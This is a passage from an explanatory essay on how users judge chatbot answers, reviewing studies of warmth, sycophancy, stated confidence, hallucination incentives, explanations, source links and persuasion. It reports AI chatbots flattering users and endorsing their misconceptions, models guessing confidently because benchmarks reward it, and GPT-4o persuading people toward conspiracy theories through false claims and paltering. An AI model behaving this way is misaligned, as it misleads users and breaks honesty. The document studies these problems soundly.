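Colby proposed asking judges to rate specific qualities instead. His team sent pairs of transcripts, one from PARRY and one from a real patient, to 400 more psychiatrists and asked each to rate the replies in both on four of 12 qualities. PARRY seemed stranger than the patients, worse at understanding language, angrier, more mistrustful and more suspicious. It did not differ detectably from them in fear or depression. Colby now knew that he needed to improve the program's comprehension, and he could repeat the ratings later to see whether he had.

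He wanted PARRY to resemble the patients in some ways and differ from them in others. Many chatbot users presumably want a similar mix, such as the manner of a helpful colleague with the accuracy of a good reference book. Separate ratings of manner and accuracy can show whether a chatbot has one without the other, which a single verdict of "human" or "machine" cannot.

Ratings are still opinions. The psychiatrists did not agree reliably about depression or mania, and even perfect agreement would not have shown that they were right. Colby had little choice but to use ratings, because there is no set of correct answers for how suspicious a remark is.

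### Known answers and a count of errors

Questions about dates, doses and voting deadlines usually have answers that can be checked. Colby remarked in *Validation* that if PARRY's purpose had been to train people, it would have been enough to evaluate how well it taught them. By the same reasoning, researchers should evaluate a chatbot that people use to answer questions by asking it questions whose answers the researchers have established independently, and counting how many it gets wrong. This method doesn't require a human contestant or a judge's impression of who is typing.

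It does take many more questions than an imitation game allows. For a random sample of questions, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of answers that are right and n is the number of questions. For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 140 questions. The 500 questions in most of Ibrahim and colleagues' sets would give a margin of about 2.6 points. The judges in the Finnish test had to put only three questions to each contestant, and those questions did not need to have correct answers.

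The choice of questions matters as much as the number. If Ibrahim and colleagues had relied only on the two standard benchmarks, they would have concluded that warmth did almost no harm to four of their five models. They found the harm by using other questions, and it was greatest when they worded the questions as an unhappy or mistaken user might. Test questions should therefore resemble real ones, including what users say about themselves.

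## Fluency, warmth and agreement

Chatbot users rarely know how often the system makes errors, but they can see how its answers are written. They may infer how reliable an answer is from cues such as fluent wording, a friendly tone and agreement with what they already think. People judge one another by the same cues, often with good results.

### Why manner is informative among people

Someone who promptly gives the exact date a museum in Kingston opened usually knows it. People who don't know usually hesitate, answer vaguely or admit it. They could invent a precise date, but a follow-up question might expose them, and a friend who caught them would be slower to believe them next time. Fluent, specific answers are therefore harder to give without knowledge, so they are some evidence that the speaker knows. Practised liars can still mislead us this way, but most people we ask don't have that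 skill.

A cue is informative to the extent that it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. In terms of odds:

odds that an answer is right, given the cue = odds beforehand × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)

Suppose a visitor asks people in Kingston about the museum, and half of them know the date. Those who know it answer fluently 80% of the time, compared with 20% of the time for those who don't. A fluent answer therefore raises the odds of being right from 1:1 to 4:1, or an 80% chance. The visitor then asks a chatbot that is right 80% of the time and writes 99% of its answers fluently, whether they are right or wrong. Its answer is as likely to be right as the fluent local's, but its fluency doesn't help the visitor judge whether it is right.

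A large language model can write a fluent sentence with the wrong year as easily as one with the right year, because it produces both by the same steps. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new kind of challenge.

Fluency is some evidence of how reliable a system is overall. A program that can write a coherent page on Jamaican history has learned from a great deal of text, and it will answer more questions correctly than ELIZA would. But nearly all current chatbots write fluently, so fluency no longer helps users much in choosing between them. It helps even less in telling one chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

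Knowing this may not be enough to break the habit, because ease of reading seems to affect belief directly. According to the essay *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, the psychologists Reber and Schwarz showed in 1999 that people tend to judge a statement truer when it is easier to process. Conversation may add to the effect. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a 2024 finding by Anderl and colleagues that people found information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article, and were worse at detecting its inaccuracies. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a similar finding from Penn State, where people trusted a more conversational chatbot more even when it was wrong.

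### A warm chatbot and the decision to check

Ibrahim and colleagues showed that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. Yazan and colleagues asked whether people treat a warm chatbot differently from a neutral one when both give the same answers.

The study's 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot gave every participant three right answers and three wrong ones. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot wrongly answered Asian elephants, which became better known for it after a later study. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins. The researchers randomly gave each person either the neutral chatbot or a warm one, whose answers were the neutral ones rewritten with emojis and emotional words. The warm answers opened with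 "Amazing question!" and closed with an offer to explore the subject further.

Participants could question the chatbot, click a button for a web search or use any other source, which makes the experiment more realistic than those in which people can only accept or reject advice. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

The following table shows the published results converted to odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means the odds of an outcome were twice as high with the warm chatbot, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if warmth had no effect.

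| Outcome | Odds ratio, warm against neutral | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Chose the chatbot's answer when it was right | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Answered correctly, all questions | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| Sent the chatbot a message | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Visited another AI source | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| Visited any other website | 0.6 | 0.50 |

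Warmth had no detectable effect on checking or on accuracy, but people's habits differed so much that this is only limited evidence of no effect. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The data are compatible with anything from warmth cutting the odds of visiting a website to a tenth to warmth tripling them. People who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to consult outside sources, whichever version of the chatbot they used.

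The only significant effect was that participants agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues consider this the most consequential result, and suggest that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when their sources conflict. But the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right. If both estimates are accurate, warmth made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, and did not change how well they told them apart. This fits the lack of any clear change in overall accuracy, since half of the answers were right.

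People could agree more with the chatbot's wrong answers without getting more of those questions wrong, because each question had four options. Someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

The effect is uncertain. The researchers tested warmth in nine statistical models, and it was significant in only one. If warmth had no effect and the nine tests were independent, there would be a 24% chance of at least one result this strong. The tests overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide. The researchers had also predicted more agreement in advance, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The difference between the chatbots was modest, with participants rating the warm one 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so a comparison with a cold chatbot might show a larger effect.

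Only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them counted it as a reason not to. One complained that the chatbot was cheerful but often wrong. Yazan and colleagues infer that warmth influences trust subconsciously. It is also possible that most participants didn't mention warmth because it had little influence on them.

Other experiments on manner have also had mixed results. Takayanagi and colleagues found in 2025 that people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more although its guidance was worse, whereas Xiao and colleagues found in 2024 that warmth did not make people more accepting of chatbots. Yazan and colleagues describe both results. *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, reports a quiz experiment in which a courteous manner made people less susceptible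 to a chatbot's false answers. A chatbot can be polite without being warm, so the results on politeness and warmth don't strictly conflict. But they do show that users don't always accept more errors from a chatbot that behaves more pleasantly.

### What a chatbot's agreement is worth

Agreement is a cue that the user's belief is right. If a user thinks a museum opened in 1986 and a knowledgeable friend independently gives the same year, the user has good reason to be more confident. The friend's agreement would not be evidence if they would have agreed with any year.

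Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. They told two sycophantic versions to be supportive, and the stronger one to do so even if its answers became less accurate. The default version had no special instructions.

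On a standard knowledge test in which no user expressed an opinion, all four versions did about equally well. They differed greatly on a second test, in which a simulated user repeatedly challenged the chatbot's answer and argued for another one. The table's last column is a hypothetical calculation from these results. It assumes that users are right 60% of the time before they ask, that the chatbot always agrees with a user who is right, and that it gives in to a user who is wrong as often as it ended up wrong on the second test.

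| Version | Correct, no user opinion | Correct after repeated challenges | Chance that the user is right if the chatbot agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | 89% |
| Default | 54% | 60% | 79% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 54% | 45% | 73% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 54% | 9% | 62% |

When the strongly sycophantic version agrees with the user, the user's answer is hardly more likely to be right than the original 60%. Real users may push less persistently than the simulated one did, which would make the default version's agreement more informative than the table suggests. But a user who wants an independent opinion would do better to ask without revealing which answer they favour.

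### Liking and trusting a chatbot that agrees

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied people who wanted advice about quarrels. They first gave language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had voted that every poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

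In the first of two experiments, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. In both experiments, people who received support rated the quality of the replies 9% higher and their likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions 13% higher. They also rated it as more capable and dependable, by 6% in the first experiment and 8% in the second, and gave it higher ratings for honesty and goodwill, by 6% and 9%.

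These differences are fairly small. In the second experiment, trust in the chatbot's abilities rose by 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 7. The comparison was also unusual, because in the live conversations Cheng and colleagues told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have disliked that chatbot's condemnation more than they liked the first one's support. The experiment can't separate these two effects, since nobody talked to a neutral chatbot.

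Users did not seem to recognise the support as bias. They described the supportive and critical chatbots as objective, fair or honest at about the same rate.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies in the first experiment. Half sounded like a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you", and half sounded like a machine. The friendly tone did not change how participants judged the quarrel, but it did affect how they rated the chatbot's honesty and goodwill. The published estimates imply that a friendly tone raised this rating by about 0.4 points when the reply criticised the user and lowered it by about 0.2 points when the reply supported them. Warmth may therefore help a chatbot when it delivers criticism but not when it flatters.

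Naveed and Fain's experiment includes the ordinary chatbot that Cheng and colleagues left out. They had 200 people discuss three debatable proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust on average, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default version. The objective version also scored lower than the other three on respect, although it had been instructed to be respectful. Neither sycophantic version did detectably better than the default.

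Participants therefore trusted the default more than the version that best withstood pressure on factual questions. However, they never saw that version answer those questions, and the proposals they discussed had no correct answers, so their ratings are not evidence that they would have preferred a chatbot they had seen get facts wrong. Naveed and Fain add that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how much it agreed, so it is unclear which change participants disliked.

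Two things probably explain why extra sycophancy brought no gain. First, the default version was already agreeable. On one set of survey questions, it sided with the user's stated view 72% of the time, when 50% would be neutral. Second, heavy flattery may put people off. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate replies about personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings of trust and competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell for the two most flattering kinds. Participants also rated the more flattering replies as more sycophantic.

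People can also like a chatbot without thinking that it gives better advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third if they had been evenly split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging chatbot more often called its advice objective. At least some users seem to know that the most agreeable chatbot doesn't give the best advice.

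### When users adopt the errors a chatbot agrees with

Ratings of a chatbot don't show whether people believe what it tells them, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments apparently did. On a seven-point scale, participants who received support rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points for the imagined quarrels and one point for their own. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. These results are clearer evidence of influence than of error, because the forum's votes provide only a rough standard for who was right, and only for the imagined quarrels.

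Naveed and Fain found less influence on opinions. Participants changed their rating of a proposal in about 37% of the discussions, and this hardly varied between the four versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the default. In a separate experiment, 198 people each used one of the versions to get feedback on two emails they had written. Those with the objective version added the most words to their drafts, but the quality of the final emails did not detectably differ between versions. The emails were simple complaints to a shop and a property manager, so many participants may not have needed much help.

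Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) found a different result using a harder task with checkable errors. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, they asked 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, which learn to make predictions from data. Each program contained four planted mistakes, such as training data in which one group outnumbered the other by ten to one. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

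Bo and colleagues designed the two chatbots to differ only when a student was mistaken. A separate language model with access to the solutions checked each message for underlying misconceptions. When it found one, the sycophantic chatbot endorsed the misconception ("Absolutely, your insight is well-founded"), while the other corrected it.

Students relied on irrelevant or incorrect advice in 47.4% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. They also corrected fewer of their misconceptions when using the sycophantic chatbot, and their programs performed significantly worse. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

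With only 24 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in ratings. The size of the harm is also specific to this design, because the corrective chatbot had help from a model that knew the solutions, and an ordinary chatbot would not. Still, the students' ratings barely reflected the large difference in how the chatbots affected their work.

People mark down excessive flattery, yet the students failed to notice when a chatbot endorsed a misconception. This is probably because anyone can recognise a gushing reply, whereas spotting a misconception requires knowing that the belief is wrong. To a novice who holds the belief, the chatbot seems to be confirming something true.

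This matters for developers who use ratings to improve their models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. Bo and colleagues recount that the company traced the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings from the students in the debugging experiment would have given a developer little reason to prefer the chatbot that corrected them.

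## Stated confidence, explanations and sources

A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a museum's opening could also say that it is unsure, explain its answer or link to a source. These additions seem more relevant to accuracy than a friendly tone does, but they help a user tell right answers from wrong ones only if the additions to right answers differ from those to wrong answers and the user notices.

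### What a model's probabilities reveal

Researchers can use a language model's probabilities for the next token to measure how confident it is in an answer. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. For short-answer questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". Participants saw none of these numbers and had to judge each answer from the model's explanation.

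The table compares how well the models' probabilities and the participants' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model and type of question | Model's probabilities | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

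The models' probabilities were also much better calibrated than the participants' estimates. On the multiple-choice questions, participants erred mainly by being too confident. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' ordinary explanations conveyed little of it.

All three models are old, and the gap may differ for current ones. With an AUC of 0.75, a wrong answer also gets a higher probability than a right one in about a quarter of pairs, so a chatbot that reported its confidence exactly would still mislead its users fairly often.

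### Why models guess instead of declining

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such answers to both stages of a model's training.

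In the first stage, the model learns to imitate text. Sentences about people's birthdays usually give a date, so a model that imitates them well will also give a date, even for someone whose birthday it hasn't learned. The model can't infer the correct date from the rest of the text, because nobody can work out a birthday from a name.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, producing statements and judging whether statements are valid. A model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The researchers imagine testing this judge on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and prove that:

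share of the model's statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of the mix that the judge gets wrong − (valid responses ÷ wrong responses) − δ

A birthday question has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the term in brackets is only about 0.005. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. The first stage of training tends to keep δ small, because if the probabilities above the threshold were all too high or too low, rescaling them would improve the training score. A judge with no information about a birthday gets half of the mix wrong, so the formula implies that the model will almost always produce a false date.

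Kalai and colleagues also derive an estimate for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appear. The proof assumes that everything in the training text is true, so real models may do worse.

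The second stage of training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer should therefore guess, since it can expect 0.1 points instead of zero. OpenAI's article on the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where someone who doesn't know the answer can score only by guessing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

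Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right can then expect the following score if it answers:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a model loses nine points for a wrong answer, so it should decline to answer if it is only 80% sure. The one-point deduction in *AA-Omniscience* is equivalent to a threshold of 50%. But Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few such benchmarks will change much while the best-known ones reward guessing. They published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

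The argument shows that guessing raises scores on these tests. It doesn't measure how much of the guessing results from the tests, and OpenAI acknowledges in its article that the tests don't directly cause false answers.

Human raters may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that the raters whose judgments are used in training often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model trained on their ratings can score higher by inventing something plausible than by admitting ignorance. Further training can also make the probabilities a model assigns to its answers less accurate. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, and less so afterwards.

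Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, another reason why an explanation may sound more confident than the model's probabilities warrant. Once the model has written its answer, the answer is part of the text it must continue, and the most likely continuation is one that supports the answer.

Some researchers think false answers are unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible question. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions seem compatible, since a program that declines most questions still fails to match the truth on them. But users can recognise a refusal much more easily than a false date.

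### Wording that matches the model's confidence

If a model's probabilities are informative, a chatbot could say "I am not sure" when they are low. Steyvers and colleagues tested how people respond to such wording. They had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of confidence (low, medium and high) with three lengths (long, short, and only a statement of the answer and the confidence). For GPT-3.5, these lengths were typically 115, 34 and 9 words. A further 179 people judged the answers.

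For all three models, participants were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in answers that began "I am somewhat sure", and they were most confident in answers that began "I am sure". So people understand such phrases and act on them.

Longer explanations also raised participants' confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants processed the explanations shallowly.

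In this experiment, the stated confidence was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of matching them, the researchers kept only the judgements where the two happened to agree. Among these, the gaps between participants and models in calibration and discrimination were smaller for all three models, although participants were generally still less well calibrated. This is good evidence that matching the wording to the model's confidence would help, but it comes from a simulation. No participant used a chatbot that consistently worded its answers this way, so none could learn that its expressions of uncertainty were informative.

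Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They were better at recognising doubtful answers but knew too little about the subject to correct them. Outside the experiment, they could have looked up the doubtful answers and saved time on the others.

### How people read hedges

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on a chatbot's answer depending on its opening phrase. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so they are rough estimates. People clearly distinguish strong phrases from weak ones, but how they interpret the phrases in between is less clear.

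The meaning of a phrase also depends on what else the chatbot says. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I*, had 50 people play a trivia game with two chatbots. Players saw a geography question and the opening of a reply, such as "I'm certain it's…", but never the answer. They could rely on the hidden answer, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look it up later and score zero. One chatbot used strong and moderate phrases, and the other used moderate and weak ones.

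Players relied on the same moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when the less confident chatbot used them. They apparently compared each phrase with what that chatbot usually said. We do the same with people, since "I'm pretty sure" means more from a cautious friend than from a boastful one. So a developer can't calibrate a chatbot's wording once and assume that users will read it as intended.

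Players also rated the less confident chatbot as less competent (2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the more confident one), and fewer wanted to play with it again (40%, compared with 74%). A company that makes its chatbot express uncertainty more often may therefore lose users, even if the uncertainty is justified.

In other experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that reliance also depended on the subject of the question and on whether the chatbot used a friendly greeting. Players relied on moderate phrases 58.5% of the time for mathematics and 49.6% for law. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by 1.7 points on average. Neither difference necessarily reflects how often the chatbot is right. For instance, players may expect computers to be good at calculation, but a language model doesn't calculate the way a pocket calculator does.

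Zhou and colleagues also mention a 2024 experiment on hedges in medical answers. In it, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the participants had help from an AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four, and they could also search the web. One group saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", at the start of half of the AI's replies, while another saw an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges on both right and wrong answers.

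| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply ever hedged | 89% | 67% | 0.8 |
| First-person group, replies without a hedge | 92% | 56% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, replies with a hedge | 89% | 48% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal group, replies without a hedge | 95% | 67% | 1.2 |
| Impersonal group, replies with a hedge | 83% | 52% | 0.9 |

Within each group, a hedge made people less willing to accept both right and wrong answers, and their ability to tell the two apart (d′) stayed the same or fell. Users can't tell which answers are wrong from a hedge placed without regard to accuracy or from a general warning label on every answer.

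Yet people in the first-person group got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for those who never saw a hedge. One likely reason is that occasional hedges prompted them to check the answers elsewhere. They reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged replies and 23% of the others. People who had no AI system, nearly all of whom searched the web, got 74% right, so hedging only made up for the harm done by this system, which was wrong half the time.

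### Explanations make both right and wrong answers more convincing

Chatbots usually give reasons for an answer. In principle, these reasons should help users spot mistakes, because a false answer needs false or irrelevant support. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people and a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no questions, reading a prepared reply from Theta before each answer. Half of the replies were wrong. The replies came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

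The last column of the table converts the average acceptance rates to d′.

| Reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Answer and links | 73% | 68% | 0.15 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 0.10 |

Participants who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. The comparison between rows is therefore more informative than the low values of d′.

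Explanations made participants more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong, so they did little to help people judge it. Explanations also made participants more confident in their final answers and less curious. When the answer was wrong and had no links, 65% of participants who saw it without an explanation wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who saw it with one.

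Many people also mistake such an explanation for a description of how the model produced its answer. It is an argument that the answer is correct, and need not describe that process. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and many took its explanations as a somewhat faithful account of how it had arrived at its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed. One said that ChatGPT was trained to produce answers "that look like an explanation".

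A cue that makes people accept more answers, both right and wrong, can still be useful when a chatbot is usually right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and participants had accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, they would have got about 63% of the questions right with bare answers, 69% with links, 72% with explanations and 74% with both. Explanations would then have helped more than links.

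### Links that people open and links that they don't

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links were the cue that clearly improved users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Without an explanation, links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. With an explanation, the effects were smaller but in the same direction.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link, and 45 clicked on at least one for every question that offered links. The table shows how often participants' own answers were right.

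| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Links that the participant did not open | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one link opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

The benefit was largest when people opened the links, but those who chose to do so may have been more careful anyway, so opening the links may not account for the whole difference. Participants who opened a link still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time when the chatbot was wrong. Perhaps they opened an unhelpful page or read too quickly.

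All the links were real and relevant, and the linked pages tended to be accurate. Ordinary chatbots do not always meet this standard, as Oumi's analysis of AI Overviews showed. Kim and colleagues suspect that poor links could make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it. Some participants' comments support this. Several said that the presence of sources alone made an answer more credible, and one called missing links "a red flag". In all, 29 participants said they had rejected answers that had no links for that reason.

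These comments suggest that links could make people believe an answer more even when the links do not support it. They do not prove this, because the experiment had no such links, and participants who left good links unopened did slightly better than those who had no links. A direct test would attach either supporting or irrelevant links to the same wrong answers and measure how often people accept them. If both kinds of link raised acceptance equally among people who did not click, those people would be responding to the appearance of evidence.

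People can also miss a contradiction when they have the source in front of them. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 21 people checked a chatbot's recommendations on everyday decisions such as shopping and travel. Each saw one reply with a factual error that contradicted a supporting source, and only one person identified it. Six identified a different kind of mistake, a recommendation that broke a requirement stated in the task.

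### Answers that contradict themselves

Users can spot some errors without checking a source. Theta's wrong reply about South America stated that more than two-thirds of the continent's people live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share only about half. In this small set, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and none of the 12 for right answers did.

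Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones, so they made some use of the contradictions. But they still accepted most of the answers that the accompanying explanations disproved. Long or technical text can't be the reason, since each reply was a single paragraph of fewer than 180 words.

These contradictions arose naturally when ChatGPT wrote the explanations, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The experiment also had no contradictory explanations for *right* answers, so it doesn't show how many right answers people would reject because of a careless sentence. Still, contradiction is a promising cue because at least one of two contradictory statements must be false, whereas a long answer can be entirely true. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight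 contradictions.

### Clarifying questions and the feeling of being understood

Chatbots increasingly ask about a user's preferences before they answer. This can make an answer more suitable, but Zheng and colleagues found that it also makes people check the answer less. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as buying earbuds or renting an apartment. Half of the participants first answered two questions from the chatbot. Everyone received one reply that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one of them.

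People who had answered questions spent less time on the replies. As with explanations, they accepted more replies unchanged, both good ones and ones with mistakes. They were also more satisfied and felt better understood, but their general trust in the chatbot was no different.

Participants were especially likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision that the chatbot had asked about. For example, a chatbot might ask whether the user wants to install a smart lock themselves or have someone else do it. If the user asks for an installer and the chatbot recommends one, the user may not notice that the installer can't come within the required week. Seeing that the reply follows their stated preference seems to reassure people about a related requirement.

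### Arguments for true and false claims

People might judge arguments well even if they make poor use of hedges and links. If so, a chatbot should be more persuasive when it argues for the truth, because true claims usually have better evidence behind them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

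Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100%. They then sent up to ten messages to GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated the theory again. The first experiment used a version of the model with nearly all safeguards removed, the second used the standard model, and the third used the standard model with an added instruction to make only accurate and truthful arguments. Another AI model with web access checked GPT-4o's claims and scored their accuracy from 0 to 100.

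| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | Accuracy of claims, for | Accuracy of claims, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 | 91 |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot moved the average participant about equally far whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory, even though its claims in favour were less accurate. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99%. The first experiment gave one sign that truth had an advantage, as arguments against a theory moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 8% for arguments in favour.

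Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not help them either. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than those against (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and as containing more new information. Invented facts may well seem new and interesting because nobody has heard them before. Participants considered the two chatbots about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, and slightly more after the misleading one.

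Truth did have an advantage in the third experiment, mainly because the instruction changed what the chatbot wrote, not because participants became more careful. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the chatbot did not really do so, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it was still less persuasive than before, apparently because false claims had made it more persuasive in the earlier experiments.

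But accurate claims can also mislead. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, for example by leaving out context. A user who checked each claim against a reliable source might find nothing wrong.

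The experiments differ from ordinary use in important ways. The researchers told the model to persuade, whereas a chatbot that gets a museum's date wrong hasn't been told to convince anyone. Participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, which made their views easier to shift in either direction, and they had no record of the chatbot's past accuracy. Some conspiracy theories also turn out to be true, so arguing for or against one only roughly corresponds to arguing for something false or true.

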